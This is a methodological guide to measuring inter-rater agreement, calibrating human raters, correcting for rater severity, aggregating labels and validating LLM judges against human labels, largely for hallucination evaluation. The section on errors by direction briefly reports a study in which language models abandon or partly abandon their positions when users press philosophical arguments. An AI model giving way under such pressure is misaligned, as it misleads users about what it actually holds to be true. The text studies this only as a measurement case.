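Raters who discuss their disagreements until they settle on one label will finish with 100% agreement, however much they differed at first, so the useful figure is their agreement before the discussion. It gives an idea of how much the labels would change with different raters and how far to trust labels from a single rater.

*HalluVerse25* (2025), a dataset of hallucinations in three languages, follows this practice. Two native speakers of each language labelled the full sample, reaching kappas of 0.748 for English, 0.719 for Arabic and 0.805 for Turkish, and then discussed their differences. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) similarly report a kappa of 0.87 for hallucinations in speech transcripts, measured before a third person settled the disputes.

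Agreement measured in a pilot comes from raters who haven't finished training, and raters who agree after discussing a set of examples may not agree as well on new ones. Evaluators should therefore measure agreement again on items from the main task, without telling raters which items a second person will label.

### Fixed thresholds

Many researchers judge agreement against fixed thresholds, especially 0.67 and 0.80. These come from content analysis, the systematic coding of material such as newspaper articles and television programmes. In his 1980 textbook on the subject, Klaus Krippendorff advised relying on variables with a reliability above 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from those between 0.67 and 0.80. Jean Carletta helped bring the thresholds into computational linguistics in 1996, when she argued that researchers in the field should report kappa.

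On another popular scale, which Landis and Koch published in 1977, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate", those from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes.

Researchers don't apply the thresholds consistently. *HalluVerse25* describes its kappa of 0.805 as "perfect agreement" and 0.748 as "substantial", although the difference could easily be due to chance in a small sample. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats anything above 0.6 as generally acceptable, which would include a kappa of 0.64 even though it is below Krippendorff's lower threshold.

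The same raters can pass or fail an agreement threshold depending on the sample. The raters with a 10% error rate had a kappa of 0.64 on balanced items and 0.25 at 5% prevalence. An evaluator could raise kappa by adding obvious hallucinations or removing difficult cases, without improving the labels. Switching to AC1 would also give a higher figure, which is why *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying the Landis and Koch scale to AC1. On that scale, the random raters in Menzner and Leidner's simulation would count as having "moderate" agreement.

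A single threshold also doesn't suit every use of the labels. A kappa of 0.70 may be enough to show that one model hallucinates three times as often as another, but not to detect a difference of two percentage points. It is more useful to calculate the result separately with each rater's labels and check whether the conclusion changes.

### What to report

James cites an analysis of 591 language datasets by Klie and colleagues (2024), which found that many papers give a kappa without accounting for label imbalance, sample size or the raters' expertise. A useful report includes:

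- how many items were labelled twice, how evaluators chose them and how many people labelled each one
- what the raters could see, and whether they worked separately
- the full table of joint labels, from which readers can calculate any statistic they prefer
- raw agreement, and agreement on each label separately
- one chance-corrected statistic, chosen before seeing the results, with a confidence interval
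- agreement before discussion, and how the raters settled their differences

A report on the rare set could give the main results in three sentences: "Two raters working separately agreed on 160 of 200 answers (80%). Cohen's kappa was 0.05 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.21). At least one rater flagged 44 answers as hallucinations, and both flagged 4 of them." Most readers would see from the last sentence that the raters seldom flagged the same answers, even if they had never heard of kappa.

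Agreement statistics don't measure validity, because they use only the raters' labels. If both raters of the balanced set had misread the form and swapped the two labels, kappa would still be 0.60.

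## Calibrating raters and settling their disagreements

Agreement statistics measure how much raters differ but don't identify the cause. One rater may have misunderstood the criterion, another may apply it strictly, and a third may become less careful over the week. Rater calibration is the training and checking that gets raters to apply the criterion and scale in the same way. It never removes every difference, so evaluators also need ways to correct for strict raters and to settle on one label when raters disagree.

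These methods are standard in school testing but less common, or at least less often reported, in AI evaluation. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long AI-written texts. Only 22% of the papers described any procedure for ensuring label quality.

### Training, pilot and revision

A full calibration has six steps, and each one detects a different problem.

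| Step | What raters do | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Study worked cases and try similar ones | Misunderstandings of the criterion |
| Pilot round | Label the same new items separately | Cases that the guideline doesn't cover |
| Discussion and revision | Explain their differences, so that evaluators can rewrite the guideline | Vague wording and overlooked evidence |
| Qualifying test | Label unseen items with known labels | Raters who can't yet apply the guideline |
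| Hidden test items | Label known items mixed into the main work | Carelessness and errors that begin after training |
| Repeated items | Label some of their earlier items again | Drift and inconsistency |

Worked cases show raters both the right label and the reason for it. For *MedMeta* (2026), which tests how well models draw conclusions from medical studies, raters studied example answers with correct scores from 0 to 5 and highlighted justifications. Borderline cases are the most useful. Raters can see without training that "Lyon" is wrong, but they may need an example to learn that a right answer with a false detail, such as "Paris, founded in 1887", counts as a hallucination.

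Raters can still disagree a lot after long training. Mei and colleagues spent three weeks training three contributors to answer 37 questions about each paper, such as whether it reported what raters were paid. The contributors labelled ten papers, discussed their differences one to one with the lead authors, and labelled five more. They finished with 73% agreement.

In a pilot round, evaluators look for patterns in the differences between raters. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of AI advice, has two raters score ten responses from 0 to 3 and discuss every gap of two points or more. The evaluators also look for a rater who consistently scores one criterion too low, which a two-point rule can miss. Ten responses may be enough to reveal that habit, but a sample of ten can easily leave out a rare problem. If 5% of answers are confusing in some way, ten random answers have about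 a 60% chance of including none of them, so evaluators should add difficult cases.

When raters disagree because a guideline is vague, rewriting the guideline is better than retraining the raters, as *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) recommends. In an example from school testing, NCIEA describes a rubric that gave 3 points for a "thorough and accurate explanation" with at least two details that clearly supported the argument. The revised version called for the required concept and two supporting details. Changes like this improved agreement by up to 30%. NCIEA reports no loss of validity, but the new wording omits accuracy, so evaluators who simplify a rule should check that it still measures what they care about.

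Revising the guideline can also raise raw agreement without helping raters tell good items from bad ones. In Im (2026), *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, two raters read 120 conversations in which an AI agent handled airline or retail requests and judged, among other things, whether the agent had followed company policy. After the first round, they met once, revised the guideline and independently relabelled all 120 conversations.

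| | Before the meeting | After the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 65.0% | 74.2% |
| Agreement expected by chance, for kappa | 49% | 63% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.317 | 0.306 |
| AC1 | 0.315 | 0.595 |

The expected agreement is calculated from the other figures. It rose because both raters now said "yes" at least 69% of the time, and when measured by kappa, this accounts for the whole improvement. The result looks much better when measured by AC1.

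The meeting also changed the criterion so that an agent that broke the policy and then corrected itself counted as compliant. The new rule may be sensible, but it means the two rounds measured slightly different things. Evaluators who change a rule partway through should relabel the earlier items, as Im's raters did.

### How discussion can produce agreement without accuracy

Suppose two raters each label 80% of yes-or-no items correctly, and their errors are independent. They are both right on 64% of the items, both wrong on 4%, and disagree on the other 32%. They then discuss every disagreement, and the more confident rater always wins. If confidence has nothing to do with being right, they choose the correct label for half of the disputed items. Their agreement rises from 68% to 100%, but their accuracy stays at 80%.

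The raters would do better to compare evidence when they disagree. If this always led them to the right label, accuracy would rise to 96%. The remaining 4% would still be wrong because the raters had agreed on the wrong label and so had no reason to discuss those items.

Ahmadi's *A Study of Raters' Behavior in Scoring L2 Speaking Performance* describes earlier findings on discussion and other ways of resolving raters' differences as mixed. In Ahmadi's own study of five raters of spoken English, discussion helped them score more easily, quickly and confidently, and understand the criteria better. However, greater confidence could also make a rater harder to correct. Sevgi-Sole and Ünaldı's *Rater Negotiation Scheme* points out that researchers have paid little attention to how raters negotiate, although the practice is common.

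Evaluators can reduce the risk by saving each rater's original label, asking for evidence before opinions, and having the most senior person speak last.

### Testing raters with known labels

Discussion can't show which rater is right, so evaluators also need items with labels from a more reliable source. Buros' *Report on the Scoring of the FCAT Writing Assessment* describes how this worked for a school writing exam in Florida. Scorers had three days of training, then had to pass a qualifying test on essays that a panel of experts had already scored.

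A short test lets through many weak raters. If the pass mark is 80%, a rater who is right 70% of the time has a 24% chance of passing a 20-item test and an 8% chance of passing a 50-item test. A rater who is right 90% of the time has a 96% chance of passing the 20-item test.

A rater who marks everything as sound can pass a test that contains few hallucinations. Evaluators should therefore include plenty of both hallucinated and sound items and set separate minimums for sensitivity and specificity.

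Raters may take more care during a test than during the main work. Testing companies therefore mix expert-scored responses into the ordinary ones, as NCIEA describes, without telling raters which are which. Depending on the results, the companies may retrain a rater, rescore the rater's work, or dismiss the rater.

The company in the earlier labelling plan could hide two items with known labels in each rating session. This would take about 5.4 hours in total and cost $270. Over nine sessions, each rater would label 18 of these items, which is enough to detect serious carelessness but not to compare good raters. If a rater gets 14 right, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 52% to 94%.

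The known label for a hidden item is sometimes wrong. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) advises checking human labels for mistakes when a language model disagrees with them. Similarly, if several careful raters disagree with the known label on the same hidden item, evaluators should check that label before they retrain anyone.

### Repeated items and drift

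Drift is a gradual change in how a rater applies the criterion or scale. For example, a rater who has just read fifty terrible answers may start to accept mediocre ones. To detect drift, evaluators ask raters to relabel some of their earlier items, preferably after they have had time to forget their first labels.

The direction of the changes matters as well as the number. Suppose a rater labels 20 items a second time and changes six of the labels. If three go from "hallucination" to "no hallucination" and three go the other way, the rater is inconsistent. If all six go from "no hallucination" to "hallucination", the rater has probably become stricter, since chance would produce six changes in the same direction only about 3% of the time.

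Smaller shifts take more items to detect. Sunkavalli (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges as Raters* by comparing the scores that language models and their replacements gave the same essays. With 20 essays, the comparison had at least an 86% chance of detecting four of the five shifts. Detecting the smallest, 19 points on a 1,000-point scale, required about 100 essays.

When evaluators find drift in numerical scores, they can estimate its average size and subtract it. Yes-or-no labels are harder to adjust this way, because the average change doesn't show which labels are wrong. Relabeling the items rated since the last successful check is safer.

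### Severity and avoiding the ends of the scale

Trained raters may understand the criterion equally well and still use the scale differently. In this invented example, three raters score the same five answers from 1 to 7.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 4.0 |
| Severe rater | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 3.2 |
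| Central rater | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |

The severe rater gives one point less than the first rater wherever the scale allows it, which makes any system the severe rater scores look worse. The central rater avoids the ends of the scale, a habit called centrality. Centrality leaves the average unchanged here but shrinks the gap between the best and worst answers from six points to two, so good and bad systems look more alike.

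Training can make differences in severity between raters very small. On four sets of school essays that Sunkavalli used, the average scores of the two trained human raters differed by 0.7% to 1.0% of the scale. Large differences are more likely in AI evaluation, where raters are often temporary workers with less training. In a small group, one unusual rater can affect a large share of the labels.

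### The many-facet Rasch model

If different people rate different systems, a low score may mean that the system is poor or that its raters are severe. The many-facet Rasch model, which the psychometrician John Michael Linacre published in 1989, tries to separate the two. With yes-or-no labels and a single criterion, it is:

probability of passing = 1 / (1 + e^−(quality − severity))

If an output has quality 1 and the rater has severity +1, quality minus severity is 0 and the output has a 0.50 probability of passing. With a rater of severity −1, the difference is 2 and the probability is 0.88. Quality, severity and their difference are in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of passing to the chance of failing.

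The next table applies the formula to two systems, assuming for simplicity that all of a system's outputs have the same quality.

| | Severe rater (+1) | Lenient rater (−1) |
|---|---|---|
| System A (quality 1) | 50% pass | 88% pass |
| System B (quality 0) | 27% pass | 73% pass |

System A is better, and both raters would pass it more often than system B. But if the severe rater sees only system A and the lenient rater sees only system B, system A will have a pass rate of 50% and system B 73%, so the worse system will appear better.

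A longer formula handles numerical scores and several criteria. In the version that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025) use in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, it is:

log [P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θ − δ − ρ − τ

- P(k) is the probability that the rater gives a score of k, and P(k − 1) is the probability of the next score down.
- θ (theta) is the quality of the output.
- δ (delta) is the difficulty of the criterion. It is higher for a criterion on which outputs seldom score well.
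- ρ (rho) is the severity of the rater.
- τ (tau) is the threshold for moving from k − 1 to k. Each rater has a separate threshold for each step on the scale.

Suppose an output has quality 2, the criterion has difficulty 0.5, the rater has severity 0.5 and the threshold between 4 and 5 is 1. Subtracting the last three values from the quality gives 0, so the rater is equally likely to give 4 or 5. If the rater's severity were −0.5, the result would be 1, and a 5 would be about 2.7 times as likely as a 4.

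The thresholds also show centrality. A central rater gives a fairly poor output more than a 1 but gives a 7 only to a superb one, so the rater's lowest threshold is very low and the highest is very high. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measure centrality by the standard deviation of each rater's thresholds.

Quality estimates in log-odds are hard to interpret, so researchers often convert them back into scores. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a study of second-language writing, used the score a learner could expect from a rater of average severity.

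### Overlap between raters

The model can estimate severity only if raters have items in common. In the example with two systems, suppose evaluators know only that the severe rater passed half of system A's outputs and the lenient rater passed 73% of system B's. Either the first rater is stricter or system A is worse, and evaluators can't tell which from these results.

If the lenient rater also labels some of system A's outputs and passes 88% of them, we can compare the two raters on the same system. Their pass rates of 50% and 88% correspond to log-odds of 0 and 2, so their severities differ by 2. The lenient rater's pass rates correspond to log-odds of 2 for system A and 1 for the other system, so system A is better by 1.

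The model can compare two raters who share no items if other raters link them. For example, if the first rater shares items with the second, and the second with the third, the model can compare all three. Longer chains and fewer shared items make the estimates less stable. Several labels per item aren't enough if two groups of raters label completely separate sets of items. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish give three to five raters per item as an example and recommend plenty of overlap.

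### What the model leaves out

The standard model assumes that all raters are equally consistent and that each rater's severity stays the same. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticises these assumptions and notes that more flexible versions still usually ignore the order in which people rate items. A rater who becomes stricter during the week therefore gets one average severity, which is too high for the early items and too low for the later ones.

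The model also can't predict individual scores very precisely. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted it to scores that eight people gave 1,600 summaries. Its predictions had a root-mean-square error of 0.89 points on a five-point scale. Items with especially large errors are worth rereading because raters may have interpreted them differently.

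The thresholds can also reveal a badly designed scale that agreement statistics miss. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models rate social media comments for signs of hate speech. The question about violence had five possible answers. Its Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758, but its thresholds were out of order, so at least one answer was never the most likely choice at any level of hatefulness. Merging that answer with a neighbouring one would probably improve the scale.

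### How correction changed one ranking

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to 6,312 ratings from an OpenAI study of news summaries. Fifteen trained raters had scored the summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 17 model configurations, with human-written summaries and the first three sentences of each article included for comparison.

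At least two people rated 371 of the summaries. Quadratic weighted kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. These values are low partly because most scores were near the top of the scale. On factual accuracy, raters gave identical scores 68.5% of the time.

Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also tended to avoid the ends of the scale.

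The correction changed the ranking. By average raw score, T5 ranked first, followed by a model trained on news summaries and then one trained on human feedback. After correction, this third model and a smaller one trained on human feedback ranked above all the others and above the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish note that Rater 10 had helped to score the first of these models, and conclude that the raw averages misrepresented how the models compared.

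That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Any correction, even one based on poor estimates of severity, can reorder systems with similar scores. There was also no independent measure of quality to show which ranking was more accurate.

Some details of the study raise further doubts. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they read, so a generally severe rater should have lowered nearly every system's average, with little effect on the ranking. But Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the statistical model separately for each system, which allowed the same rater's severity to differ between systems. If Rater 10 gave one system unusually low scores, the model could attribute those scores to the rater's severity when the summaries were actually worse. Part of the change in ranking also didn't come from adjusting for raters, since a simpler statistical model with no rater terms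 had already moved the system trained on human feedback from third place to second.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept, and the study is more useful for showing how to identify unusual raters than for determining which summaries were best.

Sunkavalli's study shows how to test whether a change in ranking is larger than chance could produce. It ranked 12 automated judges by their agreement with human essay scores, before and after correcting for severity. Sixteen pairs of judges changed places, but the largest reversal was 0.029 on the kappa scale, while randomly shuffled corrections could produce reversals of up to 0.107. The new ranking therefore gave no reason to trust the correction, though the test doesn't prove that the correction was useless, because it couldn't reliably detect smaller effects.

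The most convincing check is to have new experts each rate a sample of outputs from every system whose rank changed. Evaluators who use this design from the start may not need a correction to rank systems, because each rater's general severity affects all the systems alike.

### Ways to settle disagreements

Even well-calibrated raters will disagree on some items, and most evaluators need a single label per item. About 30% of the papers in Mei and colleagues' survey described how disagreements were settled. Of the methods reported, majority vote was the most common at 38%, followed by averaging at 24% and consensus at 17%.

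Majority vote is simple and often effective. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But voting gives every rater the same weight, whatever their skill or evidence, so it works poorly for subtle errors that most raters miss. For example, a response might correctly say that Paris is the capital of France but give a false founding date. If two raters check only the first claim and the third finds the false date, the majority label will be wrong.

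Averaging works only for numerical scores. It is reasonable when two raters give a proof 5 and 6, but if they give it 0 and 7, the average of 3.5 is the score for a half-finished proof, and neither rater judged it to be one.

Discussion is better than voting when one rater has evidence that the others overlooked. In the Paris example, the third rater can show the others a page with the city's history. But discussion takes longer than voting, and raters may give in to a confident colleague.

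A senior adjudicator can review the evidence without reaching a compromise. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI, a company that builds automated judges, combines this method with others. A senior expert settles each disputed item, and repeated disagreements lead to changes in the guideline. If the experts differ for good reasons and the guideline isn't at fault, a larger group discusses the item and votes only if it can't agree.

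When one person adjudicates, their mistakes can affect every disputed item. The adjudicator should therefore record a reason for each decision and not know who gave which label. Any new rule should also apply to every similar item. During adjudication, Im's raters adopted a rule about customers who confirm a request and then end the conversation, and they applied it to all seven such conversations.

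Adjudication can also make label quality uneven if only some items have two labels. According to Measurement Incorporated's *The Quest for Consistency*, US state tests typically have a second person score 10% to 20% of written responses. If an adjudicator corrects only those scores, the rest keep their original errors. The company in the labelling plan would have the same problem with its 60 single-labelled answers. It can still use the disputed items to estimate how many errors remain among them.

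Finally, evaluators can keep every rater's label. An item that two of three raters labeled a hallucination then stays distinct from one that all three labeled that way. This avoids false certainty when an item has more than one acceptable label, but it doesn't justify leaving a disagreement unresolved when checking a fact, such as a date, would settle it.

### The Dawid–Skene model

Voting could give more weight to better raters if evaluators knew how accurate each rater was. Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate this in 1979, even when nobody knows the true labels. For yes-or-no labels, it works as follows:

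1. Give each item its majority label.
2. Treat these labels as correct, and estimate the prevalence and each rater's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use these estimates to calculate the probability that each item has the property.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the probabilities in place of the labels, until the results stop changing.

Step 3 starts with the odds given by the prevalence. Each "yes" multiplies the odds by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), and each "no" multiplies them by (1 − sensitivity) / specificity.

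Suppose hallucinations and sound answers are equally common, so the odds begin at 1. One rater has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 and labels an answer a hallucination. Two others, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, label it sound:

odds = 1 × (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4

The majority label is "no hallucination", but the model assigns "hallucination" a probability of 0.80 (odds of 4 to 1) because one strong rater provides more evidence than two weak ones.

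Low prevalence can reverse this result. If only 5% of answers contain a hallucination, the odds start at 1 to 19 and the final probability of a hallucination is 0.17. With these three labels, that probability exceeds 0.5 only when prevalence is above 20%.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared the Dawid–Skene model with majority vote in a simulation with three, five or seven raters per item. The model was six to seven percentage points more accurate. The gap widened to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when raters missed true cases more often than they raised false alarms, a pattern that is probably common in hallucination labelling. Without raters who deliberately gave wrong labels, the model's advantage was only 3.0 to 3.5 points. The simulated raters made their errors independently, as the model assumes, so the benefit may be smaller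 with real labels.

The model needs enough labels from each rater, because its estimate of a rater's sensitivity will be very rough if that rater has seen only five hallucinations. The model can also fit the data equally well with every label reversed, so evaluators have to assume that raters are generally better than chance or supply some known labels. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human-labelled examples as a starting point for combining the labels of two language models. Hidden test items can serve the same purpose for human raters.

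The basic version also treats all items with the same true label as equally difficult. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD, which estimates each item's difficulty as well as each rater's ability. A mistake on a very difficult item then counts less against the rater.

Both versions assume that raters make errors independently, given the true label. Among answers that do contain a hallucination, for example, one rater missing it must not make another more likely to miss it. If raters tend to make the same mistakes, the model treats their agreement as separate evidence and can confidently choose the wrong label. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) demonstrates this with three automated judges.

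## Checking an automated judge against human labels

Many evaluators who check an automated judge against reference labels report the result as a single agreement figure. This figure can be high even when the judge would lead them to the wrong conclusion about the systems it rates.

### Holding some labels back

Evaluators often write several versions of a judge's prompt, compare each with the human labels and keep the best. The labels they used to choose the prompt can't give a fair measure of the judge. Suppose 20 prompts would all agree with the raters on 80% of answers in the long run. On a sample of 100 answers, some will do better than that by luck. If their results vary independently, the best of the 20 will score about 87% on average. Prompts tested on the same answers tend to succeed and fail together, so the best score is usually inflated by less than this.

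The solution is to split the labelled items before anyone writes a prompt, with one part for tuning and the other for the final check. If evaluators revise the prompt after reading the judge's mistakes on the second part, they have used those items for tuning and need new ones for the next check.

The result applies only to the judge that evaluators tested. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) treats a change in the prompts, the mix of rated models or the sampling as a new validation problem. A judge can also rate the same item differently when it is run again. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measures this inconsistency across several tasks. Evaluators should therefore run the judge on the saved items more than once and report how much its labels change.

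### Errors by direction

A table of the judge's errors shows whether the judge tends to flag too much or too little. In *Beyond Social Pressure*, Au and Noronha (2026) tested whether language models abandon a position when a user challenges it with philosophical arguments, such as the claim that no lasting self exists to hold it. GPT-4o compared each response with the model's answer to the question without the challenge, and judged whether the model had held its position, partly given way or fully given way. A human rater labelled 152 of the same items.

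| | Judge: held | Judge: partly gave way | Judge: fully gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater: held | 37 | 20 | 2 |
| Rater: partly gave way | 10 | 47 | 10 |
| Rater: fully gave way | 2 | 14 | 10 |

The judge matched the rater on 94 of 152 items (61.8%). Their labels were complete opposites on only four of the other 58 items and one category apart on the rest. If partly and fully giving way count as the same label, agreement rises to 118 items (77.6%).

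In 22 of the remaining 34 disagreements, the judge reported that the model gave way when the rater thought it had held. In the other 12, the judge missed a case where the rater thought the model had given way. The judge's sensitivity was therefore 87.1% (81 of 93 cases), but its specificity was only 62.7% (37 of 59). A split at least this uneven between the two kinds of disagreement would occur by chance about one time in eight, so this is only weak evidence that the judge flags too readily. Evaluators who saw only the 77.6% agreement rate would have no reason to check for this imbalance.

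Before attributing a lopsided table to judge error, evaluators should check that the judge's prompt and the raters' instructions define the criterion in the same way.

### Errors for each system

A judge can also distort the comparison between systems. Its bias for one system is the share of answers it flags minus the share that have the property, and this bias changes with the property's prevalence. If one system hallucinates in 10% of its answers and another in 40%, a judge with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90% will flag 17.5% and 40% of them. The real gap of 30 percentage points shrinks to 22.5, even though the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both systems.

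A judge can rank systems in the wrong order if its accuracy varies between them. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge with 90% agreement with human labels can overstate or understate a system's score by up to 10 percentage points. It could therefore reverse the order of two systems whose true scores differ by almost 20 points.

Dorner and colleagues also describe an extreme case, in which the judge answers yes-or-no questions and marks other models against its own answers. Suppose these models correctly answer every question the judge does, plus some others. Each additional correct answer differs from the judge's and counts as a mistake, so the best model gets the lowest score. Real models don't fit this pattern so neatly, but when the researchers had Llama-3 70B mark ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the ranking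 was badly scrambled even though 79% of the judge's own answers were correct.

Crayton found that an automatic scorer's false alarm rate varied across prompts. Six models answered questions about invented cities, films and scientists, and the scorer flagged answers that made unsupported claims about them. Its F1 was 0.916 on a balanced sample of 288 responses, but its false alarm rate was 2.6% (1 of 38) under one prompt and 33.3% (7 of 21) under another.

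This affected one of the study's comparisons. On 300 matched cases, the scorer flagged unsupported claims 9.3 percentage points more often when users expressed confidence in the model's knowledge than when they neutrally asked it to reconsider. In the reference labels, the difference was 2.3 points, which could easily be chance. These labels came from another language model, so the study shows that the two automated methods disagree but not which is right. The false-alarm rates are also based on small numbers, and a statistical test couldn't rule out that they were equal.

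Evaluators who want to compare systems should make a separate error table for each one, preferably using answers to the same questions.

### Human agreement as a yardstick

A kappa of 0.5 between a judge and a rater is poor if two raters would reach 0.9, but reasonable if they would reach only 0.4. Evaluators therefore need to know how well raters agree with each other on the same items.

In Au and Noronha's study, two people both labelled 30 of the items. Their agreement (kappa) on whether the model had given way was 0.395, compared with 0.405 to 0.469 between a person and the judge. Au and Noronha conclude that the errors came mainly from borderline cases, not from a systematic failure of the judge.

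Thirty items are too few to support much of a conclusion. Changing one label would move kappa by about 0.07, nearly the whole gap between the human figure of 0.395 and the judge's 0.469. The 95% confidence interval for the human figure runs from roughly 0.06 to 0.73, so the judge could be much better or much worse than a second person. The judge's kappa of 0.514 on all 152 items isn't comparable with the 0.395, because the two people didn't both label the other 122.

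Even on a large set of items, a judge can agree with raters more often than they agree with each other. The two raters in the earlier example, who were each right 80% of the time, agreed on 68% of items before their discussion. A judge that is right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes are also independent, would agree with each of them on 74%. This is higher because the judge makes fewer mistakes than the rater it replaces in the comparison.

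However, a judge can also get this result without being more accurate, as *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) illustrates. In that study, 47 business experts wrote 413 tasks based on decisions that European executives face. Two experts independently assessed each answer from six language models. They ranked the answers directly, scored them on a general rubric and checked them against a list of requirements for the task. DeepSeek v4-Pro, acting as an automated judge, then assessed the answers in the same three ways.

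The table shows how similar the rankings were, as measured by Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of answer pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order.

| Ranking based on | Two experts | Judge and one expert | Judge and average of the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Rubric | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Checklist | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

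Arnal and colleagues warn against concluding that the judge represents the average expert better than a real expert does. The judge exaggerated the differences between systems. Its average rubric scores ranged from 2.72 to 4.54, while the experts' ranged from 3.04 to 4.14. The researchers believe this wider spread produced the judge's higher correlations.

Spread can't be the whole explanation, because Kendall's tau depends only on the order of the answers, not the distance between their scores. A more likely cause is that the judge ranked the systems in much the same order across tasks. Suppose the usual order of four systems is A, B, C, D. On one task, one expert swaps A and B, and another swaps C and D. The two experts' rankings have a tau of 0.33. A judge that always gives the usual order, without reading the answers, has a tau of 0.67 with each expert. But if B's answer really was better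 than A's on this task, the first expert ranked that pair correctly and the judge did not.

The judge in *EuroExec* put the six systems in the same overall order as the experts did, so it would have been adequate for a simple ranking. It was less reliable for deciding whether a system was good enough to use. For example, it credited Mistral Large with meeting 27.2% of the checklist requirements, while the experts credited it with 37.8%. Arnal and colleagues tested only one judge, and they work for the company that created the benchmark.

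### How many raters a judge is worth

Evaluators can also compare a judge with groups of raters. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, define a classifier's rater equivalence as the size of the smallest human panel that scores better than it does. A simple version works as follows:

1. Set one rater aside and measure how often the judge agrees with that rater.
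2. Combine the labels of some other raters, and measure how often this panel agrees with the same rater.
3. Repeat with different raters set aside and with panels of different sizes, and average the results for each size.

The next table uses invented raters who are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes. The panels decide by majority vote.

| Panel size | Panel accuracy | Agreement with a further rater |
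|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 68.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 76.5% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 78.0% |

A judge that agrees with the additional rater 75% of the time does better than three of these raters together but worse than five. Resnick and colleagues plot such results as a "power curve", which lets them read off fractional values. The classifier in their example has a rater equivalence of 1.96, so it is almost as good as two raters.

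Rater equivalence is easier to understand than kappa, but it depends on who the raters are. A judge that matches five careless raters may still do worse than one expert. Combining the panel's labels badly also makes the judge look better, because it lowers the score that the judge has to beat.

This method compares the judge with one rater at a time, although most evaluators use the majority label. Resnick and colleagues argue that averaging the scores against individual raters is better than using the majority label when the answer is a matter of opinion, or when mistakes on obvious items are worse than mistakes on borderline ones. With averaging, a judge loses more for missing an item that nine in ten raters would flag than for missing one that only six in ten would flag.

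Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring against verified answers when items have a true answer and every mistake is equally bad. They consider such items uncommon, but they may be less rare in hallucination labelling, since a false drug dose is false whatever raters think, and a subtle error can do as much harm as an obvious one. Without verified answers, no fixed number of raters guarantees the right score for these items, and a panel of three can rank two classifiers in the wrong order when a single rater would rank them correctly. Evaluators with such items would do better to verify a small set of answers thoroughly than to keep adding raters.

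### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed the alternative annotator test in 2025 for deciding whether a judge can replace human raters. The test needs at least three raters who have labelled some of the same items. Evaluators leave out one rater and check, item by item, whether the judge or that rater is closer to the other raters' labels. Ties count in favour of both.

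Suppose the first of three raters labels an answer a hallucination, while the other two and the judge label it sound. The judge wins this item when the first rater is left out, because it matches both remaining raters. It ties with the second rater when that rater is left out, because both gave the same label.

The judge can do slightly worse than the person it would replace, because it is cheaper. Evaluators set this allowance in advance, for example at 0.1 for crowd workers or 0.2 for experts. If the left-out rater wins or ties on 80% of items and the allowance is 0.1, the judge must win or tie on significantly more than 70%. Evaluators repeat the comparison with each rater left out, and the judge passes the test if it succeeds against at least half of them.

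The test gives a clear decision, but that decision depends heavily on the allowance. With an allowance of 0.2, a judge can pass while being noticeably worse than the experts. A judge also passes more easily when the raters are poor, so evaluators should report how well the raters agreed.

### When more than one label is acceptable

All these comparisons become harder to interpret when an item has several acceptable labels, which researchers call rating indeterminacy. A rater may think a sarcastic comment could reasonably count as either toxic or not toxic. Most rating forms accept only one answer, so the rater has to pick one, and the result doesn't show that the other was acceptable too.

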